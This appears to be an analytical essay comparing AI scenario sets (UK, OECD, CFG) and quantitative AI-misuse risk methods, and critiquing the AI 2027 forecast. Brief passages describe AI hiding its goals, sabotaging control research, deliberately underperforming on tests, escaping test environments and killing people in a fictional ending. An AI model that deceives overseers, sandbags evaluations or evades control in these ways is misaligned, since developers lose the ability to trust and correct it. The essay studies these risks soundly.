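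The method is most common in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page by ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed the method. The UK's AI scenarios rest on the simpler check, but the 2026 edition includes tables of how each uncertainty affects the others, which amount to a cross-impact matrix in words. Unlike a score, a written entry can leave the direction of an effect open. According to those tables, for example, highly capable AI could start an arms race that divides countries, or it could mobilise them to cooperate.

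### The June 2026 update

For its second set, the Government Office for Science kept the old framework and rewrote the evidence and the stories. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI and what happens to their jobs are different questions. This brought the number of uncertainties to six, each scored from 1 to 5.

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
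|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access. Each score is a position within the range the authors consider plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than in 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

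The set's most useful feature is its two pairs of stories in which AI has similar capabilities but the outcomes differ. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier, freely available models have nearly caught up with the best, and criminal groups and states use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Comparing the two shows a health minister that slower AI progress would not by itself protect hospitals. The other pair, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, is about jobs. AI can do most of what a remote worker does in both, but unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides its goals from developers who are racing China.

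The scenarios include no policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments could add their own policies to each one and see what changed. GO-Science acknowledged in the first edition that this is artificial, calling it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The rule is also hard to keep. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems.

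The authors list other limitations. They did not give effects on society, such as loneliness and inequality, their own axis. Shortages of computing power, data or energy could hold AI back in more of the futures than the stories suggest. Public trust might matter more for adoption than almost anything else. The authors also generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption, which they concede could be wrong.

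Because of that last assumption, no story in the new set has very capable AI that people seldom use, even though, according to the same document, only about one firm in four uses AI. One of the 2023 stories, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", combined the top score for capability with a 2 for use, but the team merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for use.

### One axis at the OECD

The OECD built its scenarios along a single axis, the pace of AI progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists in computing and robotics, and revised the scenarios after a wider group of experts commented. For each future, they give reasons to believe it and to doubt it, along with a precedent. The precedent for stalling is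 the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

They described what AI could do in each future using the OECD's capability indicators, nine scales covering abilities such as language, problem solving and handling objects. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale, and in the stalled future the best systems of 2030 score the same. If progress continues, they score 3 or 4 by 2030. If it accelerates, they reach 5 on everything except the two physical scales, where they reach 4. They also wrote eight variants in which some abilities fall behind or move ahead of the rest, including a "Forgetful AI" that remains poor at learning and memory.

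The indicator scores for 2030 are hypothetical, but the team also extrapolated measured trends. For software tasks it started from METR's time horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5. In the stalled future the horizon doubles once and stops. In the continuing future it doubles every seven months. In the slowing future each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and in the accelerating future each comes 10 per cent faster. By mid-2030 the horizon is four hours in the stalled future, two days in the slowing one, 24 days in the continuing one and over a month in the accelerating one. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent "relatively arbitrary". With a speed-up of 30 per cent instead, the accelerated future would arrive in 2027, and with 3 per cent it would arrive in 2034.

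These lengths are easy to misread because the OECD counts a day as 24 hours and a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Someone working 40 hours a week would need about 18 weeks to work that many hours.

The lowest figure was out of date by the time it was published. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026, when METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours. Even the low end of METR's wide interval was above the four hours that the stalled future allows for 2030. AI could still plateau, and the team notes that this might happen after several more years of rapid progress, but at a higher level than the paper's stalled future assumes.

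### Nine switches at the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used many more factors. Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG staff listed 25 candidate factors that could change major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that seemed as independent of one another as possible. They dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan because it was a cause of other factors, and job losses because they were a consequence of other factors.

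Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a threshold. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, and another is whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out, grouped what was left by similarity, and arrived at about ten storylines. It then showed drafts to 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

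The result, CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Diplomacy", for example, a major AI accident slows development, and the story ends in either "Licensed Utopia" or "Unstable Pause". Branching makes it easy to find the point where the two endings diverge, which is what decision-makers most need to know. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but expert reviewers persuaded them that a long stand-off was also possible, so "Arms Race" now has an ending for each.

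CFG used technical evidence differently from the OECD. Its background material covers scaling trends and the growing length of tasks that agents can complete, but the team wrote the storylines first and then chose numbers to match. Computing power for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "The Plateau" and 3.5-fold a year in "Takeoff". The team also estimated each scenario's scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven AI research tasks. CFG rightly describes those scores as demonstrative, since figures made to fit a story can clarify it without making it more believable. For the UK set, the authors used evidence such as METR's to help judge what was plausible by 2030, and they warn that their high-capability stories are not a simple extrapolation from any benchmark.

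### Futures that drop out

The axes each team chose determine what its readers can compare. A minister worried about jobs can compare job losses across the UK stories, but CFG has no question about job losses, and the OECD's four futures differ mainly in what AI can do. None of the three sets has an axis for how well public services cope when their computers fail, so the shared emergency contractor in the hospital scenario would never come up.

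The builders would reply that general scenarios are only a starting point. The Government Office for Science deliberately kept its five scenarios broad and asks departments to write versions for their own sectors. That is a good answer if the departments write them. A ministry that uses the five scenarios unchanged will test its plans against other people's concerns rather than those of its own sector.

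Voting brings in a different bias, because people who have to choose five futures from 13 may well prefer the more dramatic ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in the UK, but there are some hints. The 2023 set included an "AI 'Wild West'" and an "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", and none of its stories scored above 3 for global cooperation. When GO-Science tested the stories on 32 members of the public, the participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

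The earlier futures are gloomy because the team deliberately left out largely benign ones, reasoning that a policy that works when everything goes well has barely been tested. That justifies difficult futures, but not necessarily dramatic ones. A dull future in which AI slowly makes hospital records less reliable could test a policy just as severely. The 2026 set is better balanced. Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation, and the Wild West has become Open Frontier.

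The consistency check is the most worrying step, because it removes futures that most readers won't notice are missing. CFG ruled out a US–China AI race in a world without automated AI research because governments would not make AI such a high priority without the rapid gains from automation. But governments can race to build something they only expect to work, as the United States did when it started the Manhattan Project three years before the first atomic bomb test.

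Unless there is an international agreement, another CFG rule excludes futures in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but they can both be true if it is Chinese, so the rule also excludes a future in which China leads by a year.

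CFG left out scenarios in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, although it did not consider this combination unlikely. It thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A government that used the set to decide whether to restrict open models would see their possible harms but very little of their possible benefits.

Defenders of the method can fairly say that we know all this because CFG published its rules and its reasons. Someone who writes a single story from intuition also discards hundreds of futures, but leaves no list of them. And no minister could read 512 scenarios. Both UK reports add that the real future will mix elements of several stories. For example, progress could be fast until 2028 and slow afterwards. Such mixing reduces the harm done by discarding futures, but readers can only mix elements that the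 stories include.

A precaution that takes little effort is to write up one of the rejected combinations as well, preferably one that the experts argued about. The health ministry could take combination 4, in which AI is very capable but hospitals supervise it closely, and ask what happens when the attackers' agents work through the night while the defenders' agents wait for someone to approve each step.

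## How is a pathway to harm turned into numbers?

After working through a set of contrasting futures, a health minister knows which plans to test, but not whether hospital security deserves more money than flood defences. Engineers can express flood damage as a yearly cost. To compare the two, someone has to do the same for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, and then work out how much of the damage is due to AI.

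In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts choose the scenarios, break each one into parameters, and estimate the baseline risk, meaning the expected harm when AI plays little or no part. They then pick key risk indicators (measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores), estimate the uplift from AI, and combine everything in a simulation. "Scenario" here means one kind of attack on one kind of target, a narrow sense like the one reactor engineers use.

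### Four modest changes

For deliberate attacks, the method comes down to one multiplication:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal gangs each try to extort money from clinics five times a year. Two per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. That makes ten successful attacks and $10 million of harm a year. Now suppose the gangs get capable AI. (All these numbers are invented.)

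| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.2m | 1.2 |
| Annual harm | $10m | $37.4m | 3.7 |

The harm nearly quadruples, although none of the four numbers rises by more than 60 per cent. Adding up the four percentage increases would give a rise of only 160 per cent, to $26 million.

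Underestimates compound in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, warns that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A developer could lower each of the four numbers by 20 per cent without any of them looking unreasonable, and the total would fall by 59 per cent, from $37.4 million to $15.3 million.

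### Choosing the attacks and estimating the baseline

To choose scenarios, SaferAI combines types of attacker, target and method. Its example lists give 560 combinations, so the analysts keep only those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change if attackers have AI. This favours familiar attacks, a bias Murray and colleagues accept because they look only 12 months ahead and expect wholly new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that time.

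The analysts then break the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. Finer steps are easier to match with a benchmark, and they make it easier to see where a safeguard would help most. But splitting can make the estimate worse. An expert who is asked whether a gang will get into a clinic's network can draw on every case she knows. If the analysts split that into six questions, one expert may picture a stolen password and another a software flaw, and the combined answers may not describe any real attack.

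The baseline comes from police figures, incident reports and security companies' data, all of which have gaps because victims hide attacks and failed attempts leave few records. Companies that sell protection may also overstate the threat. To test its review process, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring about gross errors, but it comes from only one reviewer, who couldn't have caught a mistake that his whole field makes.

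The numbers also depend on the choice of baseline. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many companies compare a new model with AI that is already available. If each of ten releases adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high, even though no single release looks alarming. SaferAI's baseline of little or no AI avoids this problem, but it will get harder to measure as criminals who don't use AI become rare.

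### From a benchmark task to a probability

No one has measured how much a given AI model raises a gang's chance of breaking into a clinic, so SaferAI estimates this through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine an AI system that reliably solves that task and all the easier ones but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate a gang's chance of succeeding at this step if it had that system.

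The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers, which makes this a form of Delphi study. For every number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can look up the model's benchmark score and read off a risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

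A benchmark measures success only at its own tasks, so the experts have to infer everything else through a series of judgements. For example, the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber study don't test persuasion, although phishing (tricking people with fake messages) depends on it.

The procedure also takes a lot of work from experts. For a single scenario with ten parameters and five tasks, each expert has to produce 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine agreed to take part.

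### Thousands of draws

The analysts use Monte Carlo simulation because multiplying the best guesses would ignore how lopsided the uncertainty often is. An attack that probably costs $1 million might cost $20 million, but it can't cost less than zero. In the simulation, a computer picks a random value for each parameter from the range that an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times.

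SaferAI takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that a pessimist's numbers stay together. The results then show how far the experts disagree, which an average can hide. For example, if eight experts put the annual harm at $20 million and the ninth puts it at $500 million, the average is $73 million.

The spread is also easy to misread, because it shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much damage a bad year could bring. If they all agreed that an attack costing $1 billion would happen once a century, the simulation would return $10 million a year with no spread, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's curve would show the rare $1 billion loss. Murray and colleagues admit that their method probably understates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

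### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). But if one factor decides all three, such as whether the attackers' AI is good enough, the steps succeed or fail together and the attack succeeds half the time. That is four times as often, even though each step has the same chance of success in both cases.

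AI is probably closer to the second case. In their account of an expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to move together, so a model that is useful at one stage of an attack is probably useful at others.

SaferAI's cyber study deals with this through the wording of its questions. It asks experts for the chance that each step succeeds *given* that the previous one did:

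P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

If a gang that succeeds at one step always succeeds at the others, the right answers are 0.5, 1 and 1, and their product is 0.5. This works only if the experts imagine a gang that has already completed the earlier steps. An expert who imagines an average gang each time will answer 0.5 three times, which gives a product of 0.125 and understates the risk fourfold.

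Links between the four main parameters can change the estimate, and careful wording doesn't help with them. Suppose we don't know whether there are 50 gangs or 150, or whether their chance of success is 1 or 3 per cent, and each possibility is equally likely. If each gang makes five attempts and each success causes $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $10 million when the two unknowns are unrelated. If easy attacks attract more gangs, so that 150 goes with 3 per cent and 50 with 1 per cent, it is $12.5 million. But the extra gangs might be beginners who bring the success rate down. If 150 goes with 1 per cent and 50 with 3 per cent, the expected harm is $7.5 million. Murray and colleagues expect that more attackers would try an attack that works more often, but they left the link out to keep the calculation manageable. Ten parameters have 45 possible pairs, and someone would have to estimate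 the link for each.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI and outside specialists tried the method on cybercrime and espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. Its key risk indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

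They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level was the best AI available in October 2025, when the top scores they used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The higher level was a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. Estimated harm at the lower level was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. It was significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. The lower level no longer describes current AI, because over a year of rapid progress has passed.

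The team also calculated how much each parameter contributed to the change. When parameters are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. In the clinic example, the rise from five attempts to eight accounts for 36 per cent of the increase (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 3.74). In SaferAI's models, no parameter dominated across the nine scenarios. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, so a government couldn't use these results to justify concentrating on amateurs.

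In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 appeared to *reduce* the harm. One explanation is that unreliable AI gets in the way of skilled attackers. The other is a side effect of how the simulation handles ranges. For quantities such as damage, it uses a distribution whose average depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

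average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could range from zero to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. An estimator judges that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, but gives a narrower range of $0.8 million to $2 million. The average falls to about $1.3 million, so AI appears to cut the expected damage by two-thirds even though it makes the typical attack worse. Murray and colleagues found that narrowed ranges like this contributed to both reductions, so I would not take the reductions as evidence that criminals' use of AI makes large companies safer.

 

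The estimates varied greatly depending on who made them. Nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and an AI model estimated the uplift for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, which both covered, the experts expected much larger increases in harm than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. The experts' average was above the 75th percentile of their distribution, as happens when a few very high estimates pull it up.

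The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100 per cent. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers were odd. For example, one expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the baseline provided, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

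Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They offer them for comparisons and for other experts to dispute. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with new defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Leaving out rare disasters lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

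### Experts played by an AI model

Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, far more than a few specialists can provide. SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One persona was a specialist in simulated attacks who focused on what works in practice. The model analysed each benchmark task, gave an estimate, reviewed it for overconfidence and wrote down its reasons. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

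The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These gaps compound because the formula multiplies three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage). If each simulated estimate were half the human one, the total would be an eighth as large.

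This doesn't prove that the AI model was wrong, because no one knows the true values, and in earlier tests its estimates resembled those of the more cautious of two human groups. It is more worrying that the model sometimes gave a *lower* estimate for a more capable AI, even though that AI could by definition do everything the weaker one could. The five personas also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but their agreement is weak evidence because they all come from one model with one set of training data.

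Jackson and colleagues also object that the method uses AI to judge how dangerous AI is. As models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Some experts at their workshop were wary of the method because it is new and has had little validation, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because so few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for drafting estimates and finding the parameters that matter, which human experts can then examine.

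### Bayesian networks

SaferAI's models include little about defence, which is the part of the problem that a health ministry controls. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson and colleagues, proposes an approach that includes it. The approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain factor and each arrow shows that one factor affects the probability of another. In their phishing example, the nodes include how well the AI writes and how good the email filter is, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

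A hospital version with invented numbers needs a table for the outcome that shows the chance that a staff member opens a given malicious email.

| | Filter up to date | Filter out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Expertly written email | 5% | 20% |
| Crude email | 1% | 5% |

Suppose 40 per cent of malicious emails are expertly written and 70 per cent of hospitals have up-to-date filters. Weighting the four cells by how often each combination occurs gives an overall chance of 5.1 per cent. If AI raises the share of expertly written emails to 80 per cent, the chance rises to 8 per cent. If every hospital then updates its filter, the chance falls to 4.2 per cent, lower than it was before AI was used.

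Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. If someone at a hospital has opened a malicious email, the chance that the filter was out of date rises from 30 per cent to 64 per cent, because out-of-date filters account for 3.3 of the 5.1 percentage points in the original situation. Analysts can revise the whole network in this way whenever a new test result or incident report comes in.

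Real evidence can fill some of the cells. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked on links in phishing emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails from human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent. The experiment is good evidence about the quality of the writing, but it doesn't show how many criminals send such emails or how many of the emails get past a hospital's filter. Jackson and colleagues present their network only as an illustration and acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities it needs.

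SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that mostly run in a single chain from the AI's abilities to the damage. More complex networks quickly become hard to fill in. A node with two causes needs four entries, as in the table above, but a node with ten such causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent an arms race in which better filters lead to better emails, which lead to better filters.

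### Bands instead of points

For many AI risks, there isn't enough evidence to choose between 2 and 3 per cent. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to choose a band instead, typically one that covers a tenfold range, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100. They do the same for severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. As Murray and colleagues describe the scheme, it has ten levels and breaks the likelihood into three parts:

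P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors can agree on bands more quickly than on exact figures, but multiplying bands produces a much wider range. Suppose the ministry's assessors put the probability of the first part between 0.1 and 1, and that of each of the other two between 0.01 and 0.1. Each band covers a factor of ten, while the product could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100, a factor of 1,000. That range is too wide to settle a budget, though it can still show that this scenario is less likely than one whose range starts at one in ten.

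Wisakanto and colleagues also consider a wider range of risks than SaferAI. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and ask what harm each could lead to, rather than starting from known types of attack. This makes it easier to notice a risk that has no precedent, but it produces a very long list.

### Matching the method to the decision

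For a familiar crime with decent records, SaferAI's formula is a good way to compare safeguards, even if the total is badly wrong. The formula multiplies its numbers together, so halving any one of them halves the total. If better backups would halve the damage per attack and staff training would cut the success rate by a fifth, the backups would prevent more harm whether the total is $10 million or about $37 million. The total matters when the ministry asks whether the backups are worth their price. If they cost $8 million a year, they would lose money at the lower total, where they save $5 million, but pay for themselves at the higher one, where they save $18.7 million.

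A Bayesian network suits a ministry that wants to track a risk as attackers and defenders change and has staff to keep the network up to date. Bands are suitable for sorting many risks early on, especially new ones for which any exact figure would be a guess.

None of the three can reliably show whether an AI model is safe enough to release, because that decision requires an upper limit on the harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current methods may give something closer to a lower limit, since they model selected scenarios and leave out all the others. Even if the estimates for nine kinds of attack were low, the risk from a tenth would still be unknown.

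### Loss of control and slow harms

Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own course and people can't stop it. There would still be an actor, a sequence of steps and a harm to measure. But several parts of the method would be missing or unreliable. This risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is no baseline to multiply. There is also no record of past cases from which to estimate how often each step succeeds.

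Even counting the attackers is difficult. The 700 or so OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so an analyst could count them in the formula as 700 attackers or as one, which would change the estimated harm by a factor of 700.

The key risk indicators could also fail. If an AI system deliberately did badly on tests, every estimate based on those tests would be too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such an error to outweigh every other uncertainty in the model. A deeper difficulty, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that engineers can't break a neural network into components and calculate its reliability from their failure rates, as they can with the transformers and cables of a power grid. A capable AI system may also fail in ways that nobody listed. Analysts can still put numbers on narrower questions, such as how often a monitoring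 system notices an agent that tries to leave its test environment.

SaferAI does not claim that its method works for slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. If AI gradually made hospital records less reliable, for example, there would be no attackers to count and no moment at which an attempt succeeds. Small errors would accumulate, staff who trust the AI would stop checking, and the errors they missed would feed into later decisions. The harm would come from that loop, which a chain of steps leaves out. The ministry would do better to estimate the harm by checking a sample of records every year and modelling how the error rate changes.

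## What does a single detailed storyline such as AI 2027 offer?

The writer of a storyline has to put events in order and date them. Sets of futures and estimates of harm both leave out that order, so a health minister could have good versions of both and still not know whether criminals will get capable AI agents before or after hospitals replace their backups.

The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Unlike the UK government's scenarios, *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, and its stated goal was "predictive accuracy" (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

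In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds agents that make frequent mistakes in 2025 and become useful programmers in 2026. By early 2027 they have almost automated coding, and China steals the company's best model. The agents speed up AI research, which produces better agents, which speed it up further. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which turns out to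 work.

### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, drafted the first version of AI 2027 in early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They used measured trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of the final acceleration, the AI's goals, and security.

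In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the year in the title was roughly Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. It did not come from the timelines supplement. The team finished the timelines model late, when moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they used it mainly to explain their reasoning. They made the computing forecasts early and used them directly in the story.

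Lifland also describes a trade-off between detail and likelihood. The team had to give the AI specific goals, and he recalls thinking that the ones they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. Since a story can't be more likely than its least likely detail, the exact course of events in *AI 2027* was always improbable. But a writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step will include too few unusual events. If an upheaval, such as a war or a sudden breakthrough, has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the writer will leave it out every month, although the chance of at least one in two years is 52 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange events.

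The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, then wanted a hopeful one that started from the same premises. They tried to write a version in which the world slows down for long enough to be confident that the AI is safe, but couldn't make it realistic because it needed more cooperation between governments than they found believable. In the published slowdown ending, people have only a few months to fix the problem and are lucky that the fix works.

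### What the timelines model assumed

The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer.

Their first method extends METR's time horizon. They began with 15 minutes, the longest tasks that the best public model of March 2025 could complete 80 per cent of the time, and assumed that the first doubling would take about four and a half months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to steady doubling, 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to growth that slows down. If the first doubling takes T months, then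 *n* accelerating doublings take:

total time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the formula gives these waiting times from March 2025:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | If each takes 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter |
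|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years to the wait if doubling is steady, but only eight months if it accelerates. Whether doubling accelerates therefore matters more than this large disagreement about what AI needs to be able to do.

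The full model also adjusts for cost and speed, for the lead that unreleased models have over public ones, and for AI's help with AI research. Removing the last adjustment from the second method delays Lifland's median by four years.

The second method estimates when AI will reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and then how long it will take to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. To close one of these gaps, AI must be able to work without ready-made tests that show whether its code is right. Lifland's median estimate for closing this gap was six months at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company the project asked for independent estimates, said 18 months.

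| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmark-and-gaps method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. Lifland's overall 80 per cent range, for example, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. It points out that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. In the formula, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time can never exceed T divided by 0.1, which is 45 months. The accelerating curve therefore doubles infinitely often in the time that steady doubling takes to double ten times. The starting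 point hardly matters. When a Reddit user changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still put the most likely arrival of a superhuman coder in 2026, with a median of 2035.

Lifland and Jurkovic had also treated the 10 per cent as exact, although it is one of the most important numbers in the model. Even their "exponential" case accelerates once the model adds AI's help with research. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3 to 30 per cent. The write-up fits a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves.

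Many more people saw the graph that accompanied the story than read the model, but the graph's curve didn't come from the model. The caption said that each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, where the model used 10. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems, which fitted the curve badly, and showed the newest at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland told titotal that the curve was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Alexander had presented it as the prediction of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo had posted a comparison of new results with the curve as weak evidence that the forecast was on track.

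To show that METR's results fit very different forecasts, titotal drew six curves through them, each with a plausible story behind it. The curves' dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. In titotal's view, *AI 2027* covers "one very narrow slice of the possibility space" without enough evidence for choosing that slice.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland's revised model moved his medians to 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug that had overstated how much AI speeds up research. In one worked example, the code applied a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The bug had moved the model's median by about nine months. The replacement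 model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one.

They kept the accelerating curve. Lifland argues that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. Going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task also seems easier to him than going from one minute to five, since someone who can manage a century-long project has most of the skills for a longer one. The team also argued that many important factors have no data yet, so a forecaster has to estimate them or pretend they don't exist. Another commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

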